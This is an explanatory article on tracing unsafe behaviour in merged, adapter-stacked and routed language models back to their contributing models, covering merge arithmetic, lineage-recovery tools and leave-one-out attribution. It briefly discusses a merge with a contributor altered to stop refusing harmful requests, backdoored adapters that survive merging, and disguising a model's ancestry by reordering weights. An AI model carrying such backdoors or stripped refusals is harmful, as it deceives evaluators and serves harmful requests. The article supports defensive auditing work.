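# Attributing unsafe behaviour in merged and composed AI models to its contributors

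## What a merged model is and what attribution asks

Model merging combines several AI models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine a model's output for a given input. It needs only the weight files, with no further training and no access to the original training data, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. A developer with one model tuned for mathematics and another tuned for code can merge them in the hope of getting a model that does both. When a merged model does something harmful, attribution is the task of working out which of the original models, or which of the data behind them, the harm came from.

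Model merging is now common. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that thousands of models have been merged with the open-source tool it describes. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model for business use, says merging brought expert-level skill in several fields into one model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, gives partly logistical reasons for merging. Different teams can train experts for different domains, on different clusters and with their own settings, and merge the weights at the end. No single team then oversees all the training behind the final model. On public model hubs, people can download and merge strangers' models while knowing almost nothing about how they were made. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they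 passed on misalignment along with expertise.

### Base models and task vectors

Most merges start from a base model, one model that several people have each fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Each fine-tuned model that goes into the merge is a contributor. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement, so one can subtract the base from a contributor weight by weight:

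$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ those of contributor $i$. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named the difference $\theta_i - \theta_0$ a task vector. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that its entries are usually no larger than 0.002 in magnitude after ordinary fine-tuning, though they can reach around 0.03 after long further pretraining.

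To test whether such a vector captures a behaviour, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by present standards, on online comments rated highly toxic. They then used a classifier to check a thousand outputs from each version for toxicity. The base model produced toxic text 4.8% of the time and the fine-tuned model 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the base model reduced the rate to 0.8%. A random vector of the same size left it at 4.8%, so the reduction came from the direction of the change, not just from altering the weights.

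The subtraction only makes sense if all contributors started from the same base. One can reorder the units in a layer of a network, together with the weights going in and out of them, without changing any output. Two networks trained from scratch will have their units in unrelated orders, and averaging them mixes weights that have nothing to do with each other. A common base keeps the units lined up. It also keeps the contributors close together, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a bound that shows why closeness helps:

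$$\mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

The left side is the averaged model's loss minus the mean loss of its two parents, where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the error that training reduces. The right side grows with the squared distance between the parents and with $L$, a cap on how sharply the loss can curve.

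In practice people get the base wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) found public add-ons for Llama 3.1 8B whose stated base did not match the real one, with nothing to flag the mismatch, and others that changed almost no weights. Including such files inflated the measured interference between contributors by about 10 percentage points. Even within the right version there are often two possible bases, because companies tend to release both a raw pretrained model and one already tuned to follow instructions. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes the difference from each. The difference from the raw model mixes instruction-following with the contributor's own specialty, so an investigator who used it by mistake would blame the contributor for changes that the company made.

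### Merging rules

The basic rule multiplies each task vector by a number, its merge coefficient $\lambda_i$, and adds the results to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

This is task arithmetic, and it is still a sensible default. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and merged random subsets using six rules. Task arithmetic was the only rule that reliably improved on the base model, and the gain was generally under 1%.

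Whoever merges the models chooses the coefficients, and that choice can determine whether a fault appears. Chen and colleagues merged three public models built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, one altered to stop it refusing harmful requests, one for mathematics and one for code. At coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0, the no-refusals model did little to make the output more harmful, so they set its coefficient to 1.5 and left the other two at 0.5. An outside investigator may not know the coefficients and would first have to recover them from the weights.

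**Plain averaging** adds up the contributors' weights and divides by the number of contributors, $N$. Since each $\theta_i$ can be written as $\theta_0 + \tau_i$, this is task arithmetic with every coefficient equal to $1/N$. But removing a contributor changes the others' coefficients, which task arithmetic can leave fixed. If one of three contributors drops out, the coefficients of the other two rise from a third to a half, so the new model lacks one contributor and also has more of the others. Arcee's *mergekit*, described by Goddard and colleagues, rescales the coefficients this way by default when it averages.

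**SLERP**, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two models by rotating from one weight vector towards the other instead of cutting straight across:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{s_A\,\theta_A + s_B\,\theta_B}{\sin\Omega}, \qquad s_B = \sin(\alpha\Omega), \quad s_A = \sin(\Omega - \alpha\Omega)$$

The fraction $\alpha$ sets how far to rotate from one vector toward the other, and $\Omega$ is the angle between them. A straight average of two equally long vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than either, and rotation avoids this shrinkage. But the multipliers now depend on $\Omega$, and therefore on both models, so neither model has a multiplier that stays fixed when the other is replaced.

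**TIES** is designed to stop contributors from cancelling each other out. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) sets out three steps. *Trim* keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. *Elect sign* adds up the remaining entries at each weight and takes the sign of the total. The final step averages the entries that have the elected sign and discards the others. The result is then scaled by a single coefficient and added to the base model.

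Suppose three contributors change one weight by +5, −2 and −2 ten-thousandths. The total is +1, so the elected sign is positive and TIES applies only the +5. Song and Zheng describe this step as majority voting, which is loose, since the result here goes against two of the three contributors. If the contributor with +5 is left out, the other two, which had no effect on this weight before, move it by −2. Leaving a contributor out of a TIES merge can therefore switch on changes that others made. Versions of the rule also differ, so an investigator needs the code that ran, not just the name of the method. In the last step, the version given by Hitit and colleagues divides by the number of all contributors, while the one given by Yadav and colleagues divides by the number that agree with the elected sign.

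**DARE** randomly sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, about a tenth of the entries remain, each ten times as large. The rescaling keeps each entry's average value unchanged, since $(1-p) \times \tau/(1-p) = \tau$. Yu and colleagues could discard 90% of the changes this way, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability. DARE can be applied before task arithmetic, TIES or any other merging rule. Because it is random, two runs of the same recipe give different models. Anyone rebuilding a merge without one contributor therefore has to reuse the original random draws, or the comparison will mix the effect of removing that contributor with the effect of new draws.

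The Gemma merge shows how much the rule matters. Chen and colleagues put 330 harmful questions to each version and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 (safe) to 5. With the same three contributors and the same coefficients, task arithmetic scored 3.76 and TIES 2.87. Adding the code model to the other two raised the harm score slightly under task arithmetic, from 3.71 to 3.76, but lowered it under TIES, from 3.33 to 2.87. Some of that drop may just be damage, because the three-way TIES merge was also worse at predicting ordinary text and at mathematics. Either way, it makes little sense to describe the code model's effect on harm without specifying the merge.

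### Stacked adapters and routed models

Merged models belong to a wider class of composed models, some of which keep their parts separate. A LoRA adapter stores its change to each weight matrix it modifies as a product of two thin matrices, so it takes far less space than a full copy of the model. Users can download adapters independently from model hubs and, as *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (2026) describes, merge or compose them into one model. Stacking several adapters on a base model adds their changes to the base weights, as in task arithmetic. If the separate files are still available, an investigator can switch off one adapter and check the model's behaviour again.

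A routed model, or mixture of experts, sends each piece of input to one or a few of its parts. Goddard and colleagues include a script that builds such a model from separately trained ones. One can record which parts were active when the model produced a harmful output, but the routing component may also be responsible, because it determines when a faulty part runs. Their tool can also stack layers from different models to make a model of unusual size, in which case there is no base model of the same shape to subtract. The tool also supports merges in several stages, where the output of one merge is an input to the next, so a contributor may itself be a merge with its own contributors.

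### A score and a reference point

To attribute a behaviour, an analyst has to choose a number to explain, called the behaviour score. It is usually a rate, such as the percentage of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A coalition is any subset $S$ of the contributors, and $v(S)$ is the score of the model made by merging only that subset into the base. The base alone scores $v(\varnothing)$, and the merge of all contributors scores $v(N)$. With $n$ contributors there are $2^n$ coalitions, which can all be built when $n$ is small. Ilharco and colleagues built all 256 combinations of eight image-recognition task vectors.

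The score also needs a reference point. In the toxicity experiment, the fine-tuned model produced toxic text 57% of the time and the base 4.8%, so fine-tuning added 52.2 points. With the base as the reference, the total to explain is $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which excludes the base's own unsafe behaviour. This is reasonable when every contributor started from that base, but it makes the choice between a raw and an instruction-tuned base matter again. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their raw versions, and their scores on a toxicity test get worse as the raw share grows. A merge could therefore look like an improvement over the raw model while being much worse than the instruction-tuned model its contributors started from.

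A broken model can get a good score. Ilharco and colleagues also tried to remove toxicity by training GPT-2 to get worse at predicting toxic comments. Toxic outputs fell to 0.0%, but the model lost its other abilities too. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Some coalitions may be broken in the same way, so it is worth testing ordinary ability alongside the behaviour in question.

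Test conditions have to be the same for every coalition, but merging software can change them unintentionally. One setting in Arcee's tool picks the chat template (the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's) that is most common among the contributors. Leaving out one contributor can therefore change the template, and a change in the score could then come from either the missing weights or the new template.

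Backdoors are hard to attribute because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. If the test requests do not contain the trigger, a coalition scores the same with or without the backdoored contributor, so there is no difference to attribute. Good results on ordinary tasks do not rule out a backdoor, because *LoRATK* shows that a backdoored adapter can keep its hidden behaviour after merging with useful ones, while the useful abilities survive too. Score-based methods can be applied only after someone finds the trigger, or at least an input that sets off the behaviour.

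### Three questions about one contributor

People who say that a contributor caused a behaviour may have different things in mind, and the answers can disagree.

- *Does it carry the behaviour on its own?* Merge it over the base with no other contributors and see how far the score moves, which is $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$.
- *What would happen without it?* Rebuild the full merge with that contributor left out. The difference, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, is its leave-one-out effect.
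- *How much of the total does it account for?* This calls for one number per contributor, with the numbers adding up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Shapley values are the best-known way of getting them.

If every contributor added a fixed amount $a_i$ to the score regardless of what it was merged with, testing it alone and removing it would both give $a_i$, and the $a_i$ would add up to the total. Merging sometimes comes close to this for abilities. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) traces the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, which roughly means that each task vector affects the model only on inputs from its own task. There is less reason to expect this for harmful behaviour, because several contributors can affect whether a model refuses the same request, and the network is far from linear even though the merging rule is a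 sum. Song and Zheng warn that adding task vectors can produce behaviour that a linear account would not predict.

An interaction is the part of a behaviour that appears only when certain contributors are combined, and it can account for nearly all of the behaviour. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports models that each pass as safe and do not carry the behaviour on their own, but that give harmful responses at rates of up to 85.4% once merged.

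### A running example

An invented example illustrates the differences, and later sections return to it. Three contributors, A, B and C, are fine-tuned versions of one base model. A developer merges them by task arithmetic with fixed coefficients, so leaving one out does not change the coefficients of the others. Each of the eight possible models then receives the same 500 harmful requests. The percentages are treated as exact.

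| Contributors merged over the base | Requests the model complies with (of 500) | Behaviour score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 4 |
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 150 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| A, B | 80 | 16 |
| A, C | 20 | 4 |
| B, C | 300 | 60 |
| A, B, C | 230 | 46 |

The full merge complies with 46% of the requests and the base with 4%, so the behaviour to explain is 42 points.

B is the source of the fault. Merged alone, it raises the score from 4 to 30, and no coalition without B scores above the base. A has a protective effect, lowering the base's score from 4 to 1 and B's from 30 to 16. C merged alone scores 4, the same as the base, and a safety test of C before the merge would have found nothing wrong. But C amplifies B's fault, doubling the score from 30 to 60 when the two are merged together.

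Testing each contributor alone gives −3 points for A, +26 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 23, and the other 19 of the 42 points appear only when the contributors are combined.

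## Recovering which models went into a merge

An investigator cannot remove a contributor, or divide responsibility for a behaviour among several, without knowing which models went into the merge, and often nobody has recorded this. Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, lets uploaders name a model's parents but doesn't require it or check what they enter. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) mapped the links between models on the hub and found that over 60% of the map was unknown, mainly because uploaders had not named a parent. A later count, in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found that only 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) had a base-model tag and only 7.1% listed their training data. Some of the models without a base-model tag have no parent, because their makers trained them from scratch.

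Documentation can also name an earlier ancestor instead of a model's immediate parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports a manual check of 500 model cards, which suggests that fewer than half of the cards with useful information about ancestry name the immediate parent. Many name only the original base model, which for a merge leaves out every contributor.

The weights can fill part of this gap, but simply measuring how similar the merged model is to each suspect helps little. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares several similarity measures on a public merge of three models. One is the cosine between the full sets of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The three contributors scored 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. Such scores show that the models are related but give almost no information about how much each one contributed.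 Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that other models from the same base would score about as high.

### How modelDNA fits a merge

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that estimates the shares directly, reading only a small part of each model. For each weight matrix, the tool computes 32 positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, and reads 16,384 consecutive weights at each. The positions don't depend on the weights' values, so any two models of the same shape are sampled at the same positions. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and downloads 100 to 300 MB, instead of roughly 15 GB for the full file.

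The samples have to line up because merging works weight by weight. If every weight in the merged model is the same mixture of the corresponding weights in its parents, then so is every sampled weight. With $y$ as the merged model's sample and $x_i$ as the sample from candidate $i$,

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Task arithmetic has this form once the base model counts as a candidate too. Rearranging the rule gives

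$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \Big(1 - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big)\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$$

Each contributor's weight in the mixture is therefore its merge coefficient, and the base model's weight is 1 minus the sum of those coefficients. In the Gemma merge with coefficients of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the base would get −1.5. SLERP also fits approximately, because models fine-tuned from the same base have parameter vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so rotating between them gives almost the same result as interpolating along a straight line.

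The usual way to find the $\alpha_i$ is least squares, which picks the values that make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. Applied to the raw weights, it gives mostly noise. To see why, take two contributors and write each sample as the base's sample plus a sampled task vector, $x_i = x_0 + t_i$. Then

$$\alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,x_0 + \alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2$$

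The base term is far larger than the other two, so it determines the sum of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ quite precisely. But the split between them depends on the two small terms, and a slight error can change it a lot, which makes the fit ill-conditioned.

Bin Adil and Aamir's remedy is to force all the weights in the mixture, including the base's, to sum to one. The base's weight is then one minus the others, and substituting this into the first equation gives

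$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Subtracting the base removes the large term that all the models share. The left side is now the merged model's task vector, and the fit expresses it as a mixture of the contributors' task vectors. This works well if those vectors point in clearly different directions, which they usually do. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base in 16 families and found a median cosine of about 0.0006 between their changes from the base.

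TIES and DARE do not produce exact mixtures. DARE's random draws leave each entry's average value unchanged, so they loosen the fit but do not bias the estimated weights. Bin Adil and Aamir expect the same of TIES, but this is less certain because TIES's trimming and sign election are not random, and no merge they tested used TIES without DARE.

The tool also tests whether a model is a merge at all, by comparing the error left by the best mixture with the error left by the best single candidate. The gain is the proportional reduction in error. An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards has a gain of about 0.4. A model that is not a merge can still reach about 0.25, because adding a second candidate always reduces the error a little by chance. The tool reports a merge only when the gain is at least 0.30, a cautious threshold chosen because of the harm a false accusation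 could do.

### Tests on public models

The broadest test covers 15 public models whose publishers had documented their parentage. Thirteen of them count towards the score. The tool compared each model with eight possible base models and ranked the right one first every time. The lowest probability it gave a true pair was 0.94, and the highest it gave any of the 107 false pairs was 0.66.

This is good evidence that the tool can find the right base model, but little evidence that it can identify a merge's contributors. The 107 false pairs reasonably exclude wrong parents from the same family, because those models really are related, but an investigator tracing a merge has to tell such relatives apart. One of the 13 models, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from a merge. The initial scan did not flag this because the scan looks for parents from two different families, and all of AlphaMonarch's ancestors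 come from Mistral 7B.

A separate test of the mixture fit used merges whose makers had published the settings. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two Mistral models by SLERP, in proportions that change from layer to layer, and in opposite ways for the two main kinds of weight matrix, attention and feed-forward. The tool recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a maximum error of 0.048, and the feed-forward curve with a correlation of 0.970. The only visible miss was in the first layer, where the parents are almost identical and no method could determine the split. The gain was 0.78, well above the threshold.

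The tool also gives overall shares for NeuralPipe, 0.644 and 0.356, but these are averages across layers. Rebuilding the merge with those two numbers in every layer would produce a different model, which might behave differently. An investigator who plans to leave out one contributor and test the rest therefore needs the layer-by-layer values.

Monarch-7B was harder. Its maker combined three related models using DARE and TIES together:

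| Contributor | Published weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

The estimate for the base was −0.01, close to the correct value of zero. But the gain was only 0.219, less than an ordinary fine-tuned model can get by chance, and the tool labelled the result ambiguous.

Part of the reason is that DARE drops entries at random. The merge kept each entry with probability 0.6 and divided the kept entries by 0.6, which adds noise about 80% as large as the task vector. No mixture of the parents can explain that noise. The other reason is that the task vectors of two of the three parents have a correlation of 0.987, so the best single candidate already explains much of what both contributed, and adding the second reduces the error only slightly.

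Such a close match also makes the estimated split between the two parents fragile. If their task vectors are equally long, the difference between them is only about 16% of that length, so moving 0.1 of the weight from one parent to the other would change the merged model by just 1.6% of a task vector. The estimated split was correct for Monarch, but further fine-tuning after the merge could easily hide a difference that small. Such a shift in weight would matter a great deal to the two suppliers, even though it would have little effect on the model's behaviour.

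Near-duplicates of this kind are not rare. Li and colleagues list three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each from a different account, whose changes from the base have cosines of 0.9999 or more. All three uploaders probably started from the instruction-tuned version, in which case the company's instruction tuning makes up nearly all of the measured change. Using that version as the base would remove the shared part and might leave enough difference to tell the three apart.

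Even a correct set of weights does not reveal DARE's random draws, which an exact rebuild also needs.

### Missing candidates

The fit can only divide the weight among the models an investigator lists. AlphaMonarch-7B has one immediate parent, Monarch-7B. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed Monarch alongside two decoys, the tool gave Monarch a weight of 1.000. When they listed earlier ancestors and left Monarch out, a grandparent got a weight of 0.44. The gain was too low for the tool to report a merge, but someone who read only the weights would blame a model that played no direct part.

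A complete list of candidate models can be very long. Horwitz and colleagues count about 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family alone. Sampling them one after another, at two minutes each, would take 24 days. That is feasible for a serious investigation, but it would miss any contributor its maker never published.

A missing contributor does not always distort the rest of the fit. In the running example, suppose that B, the source of the fault, is a private model, and the investigator lists only the base, A and C. If B's task vector is unrelated to the other two, leaving it out hardly affects their estimated weights, and B's part of the merge ends up in the error:

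$$(\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_0) - \lambda_A \tau_A - \lambda_C \tau_C = \lambda_B \tau_B$$

With the full weight files, the investigator could add this remainder to the base and test the result for harmful behaviour. A high score would show that the fault came from something not on the list, but would not identify who made it. The remainder would also include any fine-tuning done after the merge. AlphaMonarch is a harder case because the missing model is closely related to those on the list, so its weight is wrongly attributed to them.

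The tool rejects merges that change the number of layers, because a layer in the merged model may no longer correspond to the same layer in any parent. In the 15-model benchmark, it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B and reported the mismatch. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, while its ancestor had 32.

### Disguise, imitation and direction of descent

Sampling fixed positions also fails if someone disguises the merged model by reordering its units. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a test of shared ancestry that withstands this. In each block of the network, one matrix carries the signal into a layer of hidden units and another carries it out, and the test multiplies the two:

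$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$$

Reordering the hidden units shuffles the columns of one matrix and the rows of the other in the same way, so their product stays the same. The test then subtracts a multiple of the identity matrix from each model's product, because even unrelated trained networks share that component, and takes the cosine between the two remainders.

On Thakur and Khoury's test for related models, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.995 against the base model, and Vicuna, also built on LLaMA-2-7B, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of the chat version, the ordinary cosine similarity of the weights fell by 0.993, but their score did not change. The test can therefore detect a related model disguised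 this way, but it does not measure how much each model contributed to a merge, and contributors from the same base would all tend to score high.

No method based on weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, because this passes on behaviour without copying any weights. In tests on small language models, distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models, while fine-tuned descendants scored 0.98. If a contributor to a merge learned a harmful behaviour by distillation, its weights can identify the contributor but not the teacher.

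Most of these scores are the same whichever model comes first, so they cannot show which model descends from the other. Li and colleagues find the direction of descent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose a parent has two children, reached by changes $u_1$ and $u_2$ that are roughly perpendicular. From the parent, the directions to the children are $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the cosine between them is about 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is $-u_1$ and the direction to the other child is $u_2 - u_1$. Both contain $-u_1$, and if the changes are equally long, the cosine is about 0.71. For each model in a pair, the method computes the cosine between the directions to the other model and to the witness, then identifies the model with the lower value as the parent.

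On 176 language models in 16 families, this method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness and 99.4% when it averaged over all available witnesses. Two earlier methods that use no witness were right 76.9% and 74.4% of the time. Mistakes were more likely when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when both had changed in similar ways.

Li and colleagues also merged pairs of sibling models, and with one witness the method placed the merge below the shared base at least 95.7% of the time. They did not test whether it can order a merge and its own contributors, and there is reason to doubt that it can. Suppose a merge is the equal average of two contributors whose changes are perpendicular and equally long, and the witness is an unrelated sibling. The cosine is 0.5 measured from a contributor and 0 measured from the merge, so the rule would wrongly name the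 merge as the parent. This happens because the average lies in the middle of its contributors, much as a base lies in the middle of its children. If both merge coefficients are 1 instead, the same calculation correctly names the contributor as the parent.

Upload dates may be a better guide to which model descends from which. Horwitz and colleagues found that the order of upload matched the order of descent in 99.73% of over 400,000 documented relationships.

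All of these methods need the weight files. For a model available only through an online service, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. Given the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time in small family trees, where guessing would be right at most about 17% of the time. It assumes that every model has a single parent, so it does not apply to merges.

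### Matching experts in a routed model

A routed model keeps at least some of its parts separate, so an investigator can try to identify them one at a time. *RouteMark* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this by looking at when the model uses each part, or expert. It takes a reference model whose experts are known and runs it on one set of test inputs for each expert's original task. For each expert, it records the average score the router gives it for each task and layer, and its overall preference among the tasks. It does the same for the suspect model, then compares every expert in one model with every expert in the other. An expert in the suspect model counts as reused if it clearly matches one reference expert, and as new if it resembles several about equally.

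The reference model in their experiments had five experts, built from versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on tasks such as recognising cars, satellite photographs and house numbers. They altered it by fine-tuning or pruning the experts, or deleting, adding or replacing some. Reused experts matched their originals with average similarities between 0.91 and 0.95, and for most of them this match led the next-best by more than 0.6. For the three new experts, the best match led by only 0.058 to 0.103. Reordering the weights left the similarity at 1.000, while the similarity computed by comparing the experts' weights directly fell to almost zero.

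The method needs a reference model that already contains the suspected expert, and access to the router's scores. The tasks in these tests also differed greatly. Two experts that both handle general conversation would probably have more similar routing patterns. He and colleagues did not test language models.

RouteMark is meant to catch people who reuse experts without permission, so it is designed to recognise an expert even after someone has altered it. After 8,000 further steps of fine-tuning, the similarity to the original expert was still 0.956. This is a drawback in a safety investigation, because a match shows where an expert came from but not whether its original maker or someone later introduced the harmful behaviour.

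## Removing one contributor at a time

Once an investigator knows the contributors and their coefficients, the most direct test is to measure each one's leave-one-out effect, by rebuilding the merge without it and running the same requests again. For the running example, this table sets those effects beside the effect of each contributor alone:

| Contributor | Score of the full merge (%) | Score without it (%) | Leave-one-out effect | Effect alone over the base |
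|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 60 | −14 | −3 |
| B | 46 | 4 | +42 | +26 |
| C | 46 | 16 | +30 | 0 |

A developer who wants to repair this merge needs the leave-one-out effects. Removing B returns compliance to the base's 4%, removing C lowers it to 16%, and removing A raises it to 60%. Each model's effect on its own is roughly what its supplier could have found by testing it before the merge.

The leave-one-out effects add up to 58 points, but the total to explain is only 42. B and C together score 60, whereas adding their separate effects to the base would give 30, so the other 30 points appear only when both are present. Removing either one eliminates those 30 points, so the sum counts them twice. A's protective effect also depends on which other contributors are present, and counting this dependence more than once lowers the sum to 58. It would be wrong to say that C accounts for 30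 of the 42 points, since that would leave only 12 for A and B together. Getting shares that add up to 42 requires averaging each contributor's effect over all the coalitions.

### Rebuilding the merge

The result of removing a contributor can depend on how the merge is rebuilt. The running example keeps the other coefficients fixed, whereas plain averaging would raise them. If the score went up after averaging only B and C, part of the increase might come from their larger coefficients, and A would get credit for protection it did not provide. Fixed coefficients are better for isolating one contributor's effect, but rescaled ones make more sense for estimating what the developer would have released without that contributor, because a developer who averages three models would presumably have averaged the other two.

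TIES raises the same issue at each weight. In the earlier example with changes of +5, −2 and −2 ten-thousandths, rerunning the rule without the first contributor changes the applied value from +5 to −2, so the weight moves by 7. If the investigator keeps the signs from the full merge, the other two changes stay discarded and the weight moves by 5, back to its value in the base. The rerun gives the model the developer would have built without the first contributor, while keeping the old signs isolates the effect of that contributor's own changes.

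With DARE, reusing the random seed may not reproduce the original draws. If the software makes the draws for each contributor in turn from a single seed, leaving out the first contributor shifts the draws for all the others. Saving the list of entries that survived is safer. If nobody saved it, the next best option is to repeat the merges with and without the contributor, using several sets of draws, and compare the averages.

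Published results show how much the merging rule can matter. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged three public models built on Llama 2 13B for code, following instructions and maths. They also merged each pair, so we can calculate the effect of leaving out the maths model. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the base model scores 3.0.

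| Merging rule | All three | Without the maths model | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.2 | 42.1 | +12.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 52.7 | 47.1 | +5.6 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 49.7 | 45.8 | +3.9 |
| TIES | 29.2 | 5.4 | +23.8 |

The maths model's apparent contribution is largest under TIES, at 23.8 points, probably mostly because the comparison merge lost abilities that its contributors had. That merge combines the code and instruction models, which score 24.6 and 42.1 on their own, but it scores only 5.4, for reasons that are unclear. The gap between task arithmetic and DARE is only 1.7 points, and another set of random draws might close or reverse it.

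### Shrinking a contributor instead of removing it

An investigator can also lower a contributor's coefficient in steps and test the model at each one. The blends of raw and instruction-tuned models in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, made with SLERP, amount to such a test of a company's own instruction tuning. These are some of the scores on ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer:

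| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0 (raw model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

For Gemma, replacing the first tenth of the instruction-tuned model lowers the score by 28.2 points, about two-thirds of the drop from replacing all of it. For Qwen, the drop is 24.7 points, larger than the 22.5 from full replacement. The effect of a small change in a coefficient is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removal, and vice versa. Over the same first step, Gemma's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 77.1 to 76.2, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have seen nothing wrong.

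Such a sudden drop between two nearly identical models is odd, and I would want to see it repeated on a second safety test before relying on it.

Gemma's score also stays between 43.2 and 43.3 for every share from 0 to 0.5, which suggests the test had reached its floor and could not measure differences between those blends.

The choice of behaviour score matters here too. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the same blends' scores hardly changed, staying between 56 and 59 for Gemma and between 58 and 63 for Qwen. On ToxiGen, all of Qwen's blends score between 57.8 and 59.3, slightly below its raw version. This does not quite match the conclusion in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that no blend is less safe than the raw model.

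Testing a contributor at several coefficients can reveal a threshold that a single removal would miss. For example, an investigator who removed the no-refusals model from the Gemma 2 merge at a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 1.5 would have thought it nearly harmless. But raising a coefficient to bring out a faint effect can damage the merged model, which may then behave badly for reasons unrelated to the contributor. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* raised the instruction tuning above its normal strength, the instruction-following score fell from 75.4 at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3 at 2.0.

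### When either of two contributors is enough

Leave-one-out fails badly when contributors duplicate each other's effects. Suppose D and E both no longer reliably refuse harmful requests. The base model complies with 4% of these requests, and the merge complies with 50% whether it contains D, E or both. Removing either one leaves the rate at 50%, so both leave-one-out effects are zero and neither contributor appears responsible, although together they added 46 percentage points.

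Testing each contributor alone would expose D and E, just as leave-one-out exposes C in the running example. But both tests can miss the cause, for example when any two of three contributors are enough to produce the harm and one alone does nothing. Each contributor then has no effect when tested alone or when removed, so only testing pairs would find the cause.

Overlap of this kind occurs in real models. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a routed model with separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. The starting model averaged 51.3 on a set of safety tests. Adding the tool-use expert alone raised this to 79.1, a gain of 27.8 points. Adding a tool-use expert to a model that already had the maths and code experts raised the score by only 2.5 points, from 72.4 to 74.9.

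One reason is that the experts shared training data. Morrison and colleagues mixed general instruction data into the training of every expert, and without it the maths expert's safety score was 43.2 instead of 72.7. The shared behaviour here was good, but contributors who fine-tune on the same flawed public dataset could duplicate a harmful one in the same way.

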